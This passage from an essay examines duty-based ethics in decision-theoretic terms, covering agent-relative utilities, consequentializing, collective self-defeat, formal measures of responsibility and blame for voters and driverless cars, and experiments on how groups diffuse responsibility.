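If k is finite, Jim can take account of his doubts about the captain. Let q be the probability that the captain keeps his word. If he breaks it, the other nineteen captives die too, so shooting has an expected utility of −k − 19(1 − q). This is better than −20 if k is less than 1 + 19q. That limit is 20 if Jim is certain that the captain is honest, and 10.5 if he thinks the captain is as likely to lie as not. If his k is 12, he should therefore shoot in the first case but refuse in the second. A simple prohibition on killing doesn't specify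 how certain he needs to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, the philosopher Seth Lazar expresses duties as goals so that he can apply decision theory to them when people are unsure of the facts.

The extra weight has to apply only to Jim's own killings. If he counted every killing as −k, he would compare −k with −20k and shoot. Minimising the number of killings is an agent-neutral aim, because it is the same for everyone, whereas minimising one's own killings is agent-relative. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, classify simple consequentialism as agent-neutral and duty-based ethics as agent-relative.

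If Jim's k is 25, he should refuse to shoot but hope that another visitor accepts the offer, because he values that outcome at −1 instead of −20. A second visitor with the same values would hope that Jim accepts. Emet notes in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that an agent-relative approach gives up the impartiality that attracts many people to consequentialism.

Even this function may not express what Jim believes about killing. Suppose he knows that he will kill two people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He would compare −k with −2k and kill today, although many people who accept a duty not to kill would say he must not. To agree with them, he would have to give more weight to a killing he commits now than to one he commits later.

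### Duties restated as goals

Philosophers call the general method for turning duties into goals consequentializing. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, describes the method. We take the features that a theory of duty says make acts right or wrong, and treat them as making outcomes better or worse. Suppose the theory forbids Abe to break a promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. We then rank the outcomes for Abe so that breaking his own promise is worse than Bert and Carl both breaking theirs. Abe will do his duty if he aims for the outcome that ranks highest for him.

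Portmore argues that the recipe works for any plausible theory of duty. James Dreier likewise claims that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that gives the same verdict on every act. Their purposes differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Portmore wants to keep utilitarianism's attractive idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the outcome one ought to prefer, but avoid its more alarming verdicts. He thinks Abe ought to prefer keeping his own promise, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. For Dreier, the original theory and its restatement are the same view in different notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. He concludes that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant.

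If Dreier is right, the goal-only view may rule nothing out, since every duty can count as a goal. Smart warned that if "the state of having just kept a promise" counts as a consequence, then someone who keeps promises simply because they are promises is a utilitarian, and to recommend utilitarianism is to recommend nothing. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* argues that a consequentialist restatement of a theory either leaves out something that matters to the original, and so gives different verdicts, or includes everything and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. A philosopher could also turn utilitarianism into a form of Kant's ethics by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure, but this would hardly show that utilitarians were already followers of Kant.

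The charge is fair against anyone who infers Jim's goals from his choice, since some value of k will fit whatever he does. It is less damaging if k must be the same in every case. If Jim refuses when there are twenty captives, k must be at least 20, but if he shoots when there are only ten, k can be at most 10, so no single value explains both choices. A theorist who says that Jim is pursuing fixed goals of this kind could therefore turn out to be wrong.

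Some views about duty are also hard to express as utilities. Campbell Brown argues that consequentialists can't accommodate dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. Each outcome would have to rank below some other, which is possible only if the ranking is circular. Peterson has suggested allowing circular rankings, but no utility function can represent one. A's utility would have to be greater than B's, B's greater than C's, and C's greater than A's.

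So the goal-only view still has some content, because it requires an agent to rank her options consistently by values she holds independently of the choice she makes. But a goal-only theorist can't dismiss a concern just because it is about responsibility. lackofcheese's contrast between achieving goals and avoiding blame doesn't apply to a Jim whose k is 25. A Jim who only wanted to avoid blame would shoot if nobody could ever find out, but this Jim would still refuse.

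Other critics accept that a restated theory can give the right verdicts but say that it gives the wrong reasons for them. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, whereas a consequentialist has to start from the badness to explain why it is wrong. Christopher Howard imagines someone who refuses to kill one person although the mafia will otherwise kill five. He argues that her reason should be the value of the person she would kill, not a self-indulgent wish to keep her hands clean. Defenders can answer that respect for that person gives her a duty to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill him. Schuessler (2020) argues that duty-based ethics rests on what each person is accountable for. On such an account, Jim wouldn't need unusual preferences. He could agree that one death is a better outcome than twenty, and wish for it, while still thinking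 that he must not be the one to kill.

### Two people and their victims

Agent-relative goals can also lead to bad results when several people hold them. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, argued that ordinary morality has this fault. On the definition that Adams (1989) quotes from *Reasons and Persons*, a theory is directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone follows it successfully, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. In Parfit's example, two parents can't communicate, and each can save either her own child from a lesser harm or the other's child from a greater one. If each protects her own child, both children suffer the greater harm.

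The same thing can happen to people who care about the deaths they have caused. In an invented example, Mira and Tom have each carelessly poisoned three strangers, using different poisons. Mira's medicine can save either one of her own victims or two of Tom's, and Tom's can save either one of his own or two of hers. Anyone who gets no medicine dies, and neither Mira nor Tom knows what the other will do.

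| | Tom saves one of his own victims | Tom saves two of Mira's victims |
|---|---|---|
| Mira saves one of her own victims | 2 of hers and 2 of his die | 0 of hers and 3 of his die |
| Mira saves two of Tom's victims | 3 of hers and 0 of his die | 1 of hers and 1 of his die |

If Mira wants to minimise the deaths she has caused, she should save one of her own victims, because this lowers the number by one whatever Tom does. Tom should do the same for the same reason. If both do, four people die, two because of each of them. If each saved the other's victims instead, only two people would die, one because of each. The example has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't depend on selfishness, since both want to save lives.

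Mira and Tom don't need extreme views to get this result. Suppose Mira counts each death she has caused as −k and each death Tom has caused as −1. Saving one of her own victims gains her k, and saving two of Tom's gains her 2, so she saves her own victim if k is greater than 2. If both choose this way, she ends up with −2k − 2, but she would have had −k − 1 if both had saved the other's victims. A k of 3 wouldn't lead Jim to refuse the captain's offer, but here it is enough to double the number of deaths.

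The numbers match those of "Thirst for Blood", a case from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau (2019). Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children, and each has a drug that can reduce their own killings by one or the other's by two. Forcehimes and Semrau think a moral theory must never imply that everyone has more reason to prefer the result of all acting wrongly to the result of all acting rightly. They argue that agent-relative consequentialism fails this test, because it implies that both killers should use the drug on themselves.

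### What defenders say

*Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton 2020) replies that this is essentially Parfit's old problem and that Parfit's solution still works. Parfit added two rules to ordinary morality for cases where following it would be self-defeating. The first is that everyone should ideally do whatever best achieves the aims of each. The second is that each person should do this if enough others will do it to leave them all better off than if nobody had. So Mira should save Tom's victims if Tom will save hers.

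A consequentialist can't simply add rules, so Hammerton changes the ranking of outcomes. For each person, the outcome in which everyone cooperates now ranks above every outcome in which they don't. With a k of 3, Mira originally valued the four outcomes as follows.

| | Tom saves his own victim | Tom saves Mira's victims |
|---|---|---|
| Mira saves her own victim | −8 | −3 |
| Mira saves Tom's victims | −9 | −4 |

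The revision has to raise the −4 outcome above the −3 outcome. Suppose Mira values the first at −2. She should then save Tom's victims if he will save hers, and otherwise save her own. If she is unsure, she should cooperate when she thinks he is more likely than not to do so. The revised goals make cooperation stable but don't guarantee it. Two people who each expect the other not to cooperate will still let four victims die, much as Psy-Kosh's donors could settle on the worse of two answers.

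No k above 2 gives Mira's original formula this ranking, so the revised goals are no longer only about deaths. She must also value the fact that she and Tom cooperated. This looks like the kind of adjustment that made critics call restated duties empty. Hammerton expects the objection that such additions are ad hoc and replies that theorists may make small repairs to an otherwise plausible theory. He adds that these repairs correct the mistake of judging acts one at a time, which Parfit's test for the two gunmen was also meant to correct. Frank Jackson disputes that judging acts this way is a mistake.

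Kieran Setiya and several earlier critics of Parfit think ordinary morality needs no repair, because it already contains rules or assumptions that prevent self-defeat. For instance, one could say that Mira owes her victims the best chance of rescue she can get them, whoever carries it out, so she has a duty to arrange an exchange with Tom if she can. This helps people who can make a bargain and trust each other to keep it, but Mira and Tom can't communicate.

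How much self-defeat counts against a theory also depends on the kind of theory. A review of Parfit's book in The New York Review of Books suggested that self-defeat might weaken a theory of self-interest without refuting it, but seemed fatal to a moral theory, which has to guide how we all act. A decision theory is closer to the first kind, since it only has to guide one agent in pursuing her goals as well as she can. Mira did as well as she could by her own goals, given what Tom did. A goal-only theorist can therefore blame the bad result on the goals and keep the decision theory.

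The theory of choice still affects the result. If Mira and Tom reason so similarly that their decisions are linked, and both follow EDT or FDT, each will compare only −8 with −4 and save the other's victims, without having to revise their goals. But two strangers who happen to have caused similar accidents may not reason so similarly, and followers of CDT would each save one of their own victims even if they reasoned alike.

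Agents who try to minimise the total number of deaths avoid the problem. Mira would save two of Tom's victims whatever she expected him to do, since that always means one fewer death. Parfit (2016) later argued similarly that each of us should try to minimise the number of people harmed by what we all do together. But if Jim accepts this view, he gives no extra weight to his own killings, so he should shoot one captive even if that saves only one other.

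## A committee vote: measuring blame, and what people do when they share it

Jim would know which death he had caused. A committee member who votes for a harmful policy can't be so sure what harm she caused, because other people vote for it too. If she wants to give extra weight to harm she is responsible for, she needs to know how responsible she is when, say, seven of eleven members voted yes. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to measure responsibility, at first for judging past acts and later for helping machines to plan.

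### Counting the votes that would have to change

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), start from the ordinary test of causation, under which a vote caused the result if the result would have been different without it. When a measure passes by 6 votes to 5, every yes vote meets this test. When it passes by 11 to 0, no vote does, so the result seems to have no cause. Halpern and Judea Pearl had already relaxed the test to address this problem, so that, roughly, a vote also counts as a cause if changing some of the other votes would make it pivotal.

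Chockler and Halpern turn the number of changes into a degree of responsibility,

1/(k + 1),

where k is the fewest other votes that must change before hers is pivotal. A person who is not a cause at all has a degree of zero. At 6–5 nothing else needs to change, so k is 0 and each yes voter has a degree of 1. At 7–4 one other yes voter must switch first, so the degree is 1/2. At 11–0 five others must switch, and the degree is 1/6.

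| Result | Other votes that must change | Degree of each yes voter | Sum over yes voters | Marginal contribution of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 | 0 |

A voter's marginal contribution drops to zero as soon as the proposal passes with more votes than it needs, so by that standard nobody is to blame. The degree of responsibility falls more slowly as the margin grows and never reaches zero for a yes voter. Unlike Shapley values, degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total.

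The degree of responsibility depends on which changes we consider. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If we record only who threw, each child has a degree of 1/2. If we also record whose rock hit, Billy is no longer a cause. Suzy's degree then rises to 1, because we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and ask what would have happened without her throw. But Billy never misses, so a world in which he throws and the bottle survives may be too unreasonable to consider. If we exclude it, her degree returns to 1/2.

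*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) has a similar example with block votes. One voter casts eight votes and a second casts a few, all for the winner. The first voter has a degree of responsibility of 1. The second has a degree of 1/2 if the first could have split his votes four and four, since the second would then have decided the result. If blocks can't be split, the second voter could not have been pivotal, so his degree is 0. If they can, his degree would still be 1/2 if he had one vote and the first voter had 1,000. The measure depends on how many changes it would take to make him pivotal, not on how likely those changes were.

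### Blame and what the voter believed

Degrees of responsibility depend on what actually happened, which the voter may not have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, the degree of responsibility she should have expected given her beliefs before she acted. If she thinks situation s has probability P(s), her degree of blame is

the sum over all s of P(s) × her degree of responsibility in s.

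They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have zero, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had a blank could be fully responsible and have no blame.

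The committee's figures work the same way. Suppose a yes voter thinks that each of her ten colleagues has an independent 50 per cent chance of voting yes. Her degree of blame, averaged over all possible results and counted as zero when the measure fails, is 0.40. If she thinks each colleague has a 90 per cent chance of voting yes, it falls to 0.21, although the measure is almost certain to pass.

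A voter could try to escape blame by not finding out what a measure will do. Chockler and Halpern discuss this problem using the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. Given what he believed, he has no blame for a patient's death. A lawyer could argue that he should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Given what he would then have believed, his blame is high. The formula works with either set of beliefs but doesn't determine which one a court should use. Chockler and Halpern also don't claim to have defined moral responsibility. They say that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but that to judge whether he acted wrongly we also need to consider his alternatives.

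### An allowance for cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), bring in the alternatives. They compare an act a with another act b that the agent could have chosen. Let d be the amount by which a made the bad outcome more likely than b would have, or zero if it didn't. Let c(a) and c(b) be the costs of the two acts. The blameworthiness of a relative to b is then

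d × [N − max(c(b) − c(a), 0)] ÷ N.

N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative gives.

The bracket lowers blameworthiness when acting otherwise would have had a cost. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. His inaction raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, so d is 1, but few people would blame him. If N is only slightly larger than the cost of dying, his blameworthiness is close to zero. The larger N is, the less the cost reduces his blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of N is somewhat subjective, and expect it to vary with the situation.

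For a committee member, d is the chance that her vote is pivotal, which is about 25 per cent if each of her ten colleagues is equally likely to vote either way. If voting no would have cost her 20 more than voting yes, her blameworthiness is 0.25 × 80/100, or 0.20, when N is 100, and 0.05 when N is 25. If each colleague instead has a 90 per cent chance of voting yes, her chance of being pivotal falls to about 0.15 per cent, and she is hardly blameworthy whatever N is.

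Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this consequence disconcerting. In their example, the fish stocks collapse because none of the fishermen limits his catch. If each had good reason to expect the others to overfish, each has very low blameworthiness, possibly much less than an equal share. Yet if we treat the fishermen as a single agent, that agent could have prevented the collapse and has a blameworthiness close to 1. They suggest that Chockler and Halpern's degrees might help divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the details to further research.

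Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want these definitions partly because driverless cars and other AI systems increasingly act with people or on their behalf, and they think such systems will need a way to evaluate moral responsibility. Their formula suits a program that already maximises expected utility, since it uses the same causal models, probabilities and costs. But being able to calculate how blameworthy each act would be doesn't by itself give a program a reason to choose the least blameworthy one.

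### Hoping for a larger majority

Suppose Ruth sits on the committee of eleven. The measure would do harm that she values at −60, and her party will do her a favour worth 20 if she votes yes, whether or not the measure passes. She decides to count the harm in proportion to her degree of responsibility for it. If she votes no, her degree of responsibility is zero, so she values that vote at 0.

| Other yes votes | Ruth's degree if she votes yes | Value she gives to voting yes | True gain from voting yes instead of no |
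|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 − 60 = −40 | −40 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 20 − 30 = −10 | 20 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 20 − 15 = 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 1/6 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 |

A goal-only voter with the same concern about the harm would use the last column. Such a voter says yes as soon as six others do, because the measure will then pass anyway. Ruth holds out longer. If minimising her responsibility were her only aim, she would never vote yes, and a committee of people like her would never pass the measure.

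Her rule goes wrong when she considers how she would like others to vote. If she is going to vote yes, she prefers a result of 11–0 to one of 6–5 because it lowers her degree from 1 to 1/6, even though the measure does the same harm either way. Unlike a goal-only voter, she therefore has a reason to persuade the five opponents to join her.

A larger majority can even make the harm more likely. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers who want a fault-tolerant system should ensure that no component has a high degree of responsibility for the result. If any one of three states of a program would satisfy its specification, each has a degree of 1/3, and the program can survive the failure of two. Votes work the same way. Suppose the committee must confirm its decision next week, and each yes voter has an independent 10 per cent chance of switching to no, while the no voters stay as they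 are. A 6–5 majority has a 53 per cent chance of surviving, but an 11–0 majority is almost certain to survive. Ruth's wish for a low degree of responsibility therefore favours a large majority, which makes the harmful measure harder to stop.

### Planning to avoid responsibility

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) uses a different notion of responsibility that guides choice better. An agent is "passively responsible" for a result if, given what everyone else did, she could have prevented it by acting differently. In a vote, this means her vote was pivotal. Before acting, she finds the worst result that each strategy could make her responsible for, and picks the strategy whose worst result is least bad.

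They prove that this is the same as minimising worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the result an agent gets and the best she could have got, given what the others did. They work with ranked lists of values, but Ruth's case illustrates the idea with numbers if she now counts the whole harm whenever the measure passes.

| Other yes votes | Result of voting yes | Result of voting no | Regret after yes | Regret after no |
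|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Exactly 5 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 6 or more | −40 | −60 | 0 | 20 |

The worst regret is 40 if she votes yes and 20 if she votes no, so she should vote no.

Parker and colleagues also let agents offer excuses. If Ruth votes yes and turns out to be pivotal, she can reply that voting yes would have been better had the others voted differently. To avoid responsibility that no such excuse removes, an agent only needs a strategy that isn't dominated, meaning that no alternative is at least as good whatever the others do and sometimes better. Neither of Ruth's votes dominates the other, so both pass this test. Parker and colleagues prove that there is always at least one undominated strategy that also minimises regret, and they recommend that agents choose such a strategy.

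In their abstract, Parker and colleagues say these strategies minimise "expected" responsibility, but the quantity is a worst case, not an average, because the model contains no probabilities. To maximise expected utility, Ruth should vote yes whenever her chance of being pivotal is below one third, but to minimise her worst-case regret, she should vote no even if that chance is one in a million. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that strategies with the smallest worst-case regret are not always preferable, and that avoiding dominated strategies may be enough for some purposes.

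The theorem is somewhat reassuring for people who want machines to take account of responsibility, since a machine that avoids responsibility in this sense won't choose a pointlessly bad strategy. But a goal-only theorist could conclude from it that talk of responsibility adds nothing. Regret and dominance depend only on what the agent values and what she could have achieved, so a machine could use them without any idea of responsibility.

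Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, make responsibility a separate term. Each agent maximises

expected payoff − λ × its degree of responsibility for a bad outcome,

where the number λ sets how much responsibility matters. They measure responsibility with a version of the Shapley value, and assume that anyone outside the group under consideration does their best to prevent the outcome.

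In their example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction and crash unless at least one of them stops. If the first car brakes, it fails to stop 20 per cent of the time. The second fails 60 per cent of the time. If both brake, the chance of a crash is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Suppose that neither brakes, and they crash. If the second car had braked, the first car's decision not to brake would have raised the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.60, an increase of 0.48. Given that the second car did not brake, the first car's decision raised the chance from 0.20 to 1, an increase of 0.80. The average of the two increases gives the first car a degree of responsibility of 0.64. The same method gives the second car 0.24. The first car is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The two degrees add up to 0.88, which excludes the 0.12 chance of a crash that would have remained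 even if both cars had braked.

If the first car brakes and the second doesn't, the first car's responsibility is zero and the chance of a crash falls to 20 per cent, so avoiding responsibility also helps to avoid harm. The rule doesn't entirely remove Ruth's problem, though. On the committee, it gives each yes voter an equal share of responsibility for a measure that passes, a sixth at 6–5 and an eleventh at 11–0. A yes voter with a large λ still prefers that more members vote yes. Mu and Najib show how to compute Nash equilibria, but an equilibrium among agents who dislike responsibility needn't be the outcome that does the least harm.

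*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), a paper on robot movement, avoids part of this difficulty by scoring an agent on how much its movement reduces the actions open to others. In one demonstration, an agent tries different accelerations and picks the one that restricts its neighbours least, on average, while avoiding collisions. It cannot improve its score just by finding others to share the blame. But it has to predict what its neighbours will do, and the score covers only its effect on their freedom to move, which is one goal among many.

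### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people in groups behave as if they were less responsible, using real money and real mice. Of their 252 subjects, mostly undergraduates, 124 decided alone whether to receive €10 and have a mouse gassed, or receive nothing and let it live. They had seen a video of mice dying this way. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of their group would choose. Anyone who chose killing received €10, and if at least one person did, all eight of the group's mice died.

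People were significantly more likely to choose killing in groups than alone. Each of the 16 groups had at least one member who chose it, so all the mice in that condition died. The mice were healthy and had been bred for research, but laboratories no longer needed them and would otherwise have gassed them. The experiment therefore saved some of the mice, though subjects learned this only afterwards.

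A calculation shows why a person who cares about mice might still take the money in a group. Suppose she values each mouse's life at v euros. Alone, she should spare the mouse if v is more than 10. In a group, sparing helps only if the other seven also spare. If the chance of that is q, sparing saves 8q mice on average, and she should do it if 8qv is more than 10. If each of the others is equally likely to kill or spare, q is 1/128, and v would have to be more than €160. Sparing is more attractive in the group than alone only if q is above one eighth, which requires each of the others to spare with a probability of at least 74 per cent.

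Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives a different prediction. If m members of the group choose killing, each has a degree of 1/m for the deaths of eight mice, or the equivalent of 8/m mice. Since m is at most 8, each killer is responsible for at least one mouse, as much as a person who decides alone. So if people valued every mouse equally and divided responsibility this way, they should have been no more willing to kill in groups. They were more willing, which fits the marginal calculation better. But Falk and colleagues note that people need not value eight mice eight times as much as one. If people feel that eight deaths are hardly worse than one, dividing responsibility could also explain the increase.

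Subjects who thought their choice was more likely to be pivotal were also less likely to choose killing. They gave these estimates just after deciding, so some may have adjusted them to excuse what they had done. Falk and colleagues checked this in a second experiment, in which subjects chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. People who only read the instructions, and so had nothing to excuse, made predictions very similar to those of the people who chose.

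Subjects in the charity experiment also made more selfish choices in groups. When they repeated the experiment, those in groups became more selfish, while those who decided alone did not change on average. In another version, group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices. Once somebody had chosen the money, almost nobody who chose later gave it up.

### Handing the choice to someone else

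A group can also change who makes the final choice. Falk and colleagues cite an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) in which subjects could choose a fair or an unfair division of money, or delegate the choice to another person. The people who lost out could then punish the others. They punished mainly the person who made the final decision, so delegating shifted much of the blame. The chance to shift blame was a strong motive for delegating.

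Suppose, using invented numbers, that the unfair division gains a selfish person 4 more than the fair one, and that the losers will punish her by 5 if she chooses it herself but by only 1 if her delegate does. Choosing it herself would leave her 1 worse off than the fair division. If there is a 50 per cent chance that her delegate will choose it, delegating would leave her 1.5 better off on average. The goal-only view would therefore recommend that she delegate, although the losers are no better off when someone else makes the unfair choice.

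Neither experiment can settle what is rational, because people with different aims and theories would make the same choices. A subject who kills in a group may be weighing the expected number of deaths, trying to keep her conscience clear, or looking for an excuse to take the money. Even if we knew her aims, the right choice could depend on the decision theory. If the eight members of her group reason exactly alike, a follower of EDT who values a mouse at €2 should spare the mice, because the others will choose as she does and the eight lives are worth €16 to her. A follower of CDT who expects somebody else to kill should take the €10. Someone who thinks it wrong to choose a killing for money, even if her choice makes no difference, will refuse the money under either theory.

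People who say that someone else would have done what they did don't always think this excuses them. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, who went to prison for his part in concealing the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it".

### Blame as an incentive

Blame could still be useful in a group because of its effects. Suppose each of the eleven members of Ruth's committee gets a private favour worth 20 for voting yes, and the measure passes by 11 to 0. No member can stop it alone, so even those who dislike the harm it causes have a reason to take the favour. An outsider who wants to change this can attach a penalty to blame, such as a fine or a loss of reputation.

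If the outsider blames only pivotal voters, nobody pays anything at 11–0, so the members will go on voting yes however large the penalty is. If he fines each yes voter an amount F multiplied by her degree of responsibility, she pays F/6 at 11–0. When F is above 120, the fine is more than the favour is worth, so she does better to vote no. As others switch to no, each remaining yes voter's degree of responsibility rises, and so does her fine, until the measure fails. If he instead divides F equally among the yes voters, it must be above 220 to have the same effect. A flat fine on every yes vote need only be slightly more than 20.

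This is a good argument for blaming people whose choices made no difference by themselves. It is consistent with the goal-only view, since the members treat the fine like any other cost.

To use blame in this way, the outsider needs to find somebody to blame. *Higher-Order Responsibility* bases part of its case on the claim that assigning individual responsibility to at least one party "fosters accountability and enhances trust", though it offers a logical analysis, not evidence about behaviour. A common test of responsibility, also used in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), is whether the person could have guaranteed that the harm wouldn't happen. But by this test, nobody in a group that killed its mice was responsible, since any other member could have had them killed anyway.

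Having people act in turn can help. In an example from *Higher-Order Responsibility*, either of two factories can kill the fish in a river by dumping a pollutant. If they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish will live. If the second factory decides after the first has refrained, it can save the fish, and is responsible if it dumps. But if the first has already dumped, the second can't save them. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) extends the problem to three factories and three lakes, where some sequences of choices again leave no factory able to prevent the harm at any point. The charity experiment suggests how much this matters, because once one person had taken the money, those who followed had almost no reason to hold back.

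People who share blame can't be relied on to divide it fairly. In a two-person game reported in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people claimed more of the credit for shared successes than of the blame for shared failures, by an average of 0.081. AI agents that played the game showed less of this bias.

Outsiders' judgements don't match the formal measures either. In *Good Decisions, Good Causes*, Johnson and Rips (2013) asked 50 people about someone who used a fertiliser with a 50 per cent chance of turning a shrub's flowers red, and succeeded. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated her responsibility at 6.74 when the other fertiliser had a 10 per cent chance of working and 6.60 when it had a 30 per cent chance, although her choice raised the chance of success by twice as much in the first case. When the other fertiliser had a 70 or 90 per cent chance, the ratings were 5.68 and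 5.60. People seemed to care whether she had picked the best option, not how much better it was. These cases involved one person and a good outcome, so people may judge a committee's mistakes differently.

Misdirected blame can also lead groups to make worse decisions. Suppose a measure has a 90 per cent chance of a gain of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 300, so its expected value is 60. If members' reputations suffer when it fails but they get no credit when it succeeds, those who care mostly about their own record will vote against it. Blame can also give members a reason to delegate the decision, or to recruit more supporters so that each bears less of the blame.

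The amount of blame people deserve can differ from the amount needed to deter them. Suppose the measure passes by 6 to 5, and voting no would have cost one yes voter 5 and another 50. With N at 100, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives the first a blameworthiness of 0.95 and the second only 0.50, which seems fair, since the second had more to lose by voting no. But if an outsider sets each voter's penalty by multiplying her blameworthiness by a fine of 60, the first faces a penalty of 57 and will vote no, while the second faces 30 and will still vote yes. Any penalty above 5 would deter the first voter, but the second needs one above 50, even though the formula assigns her less blame.
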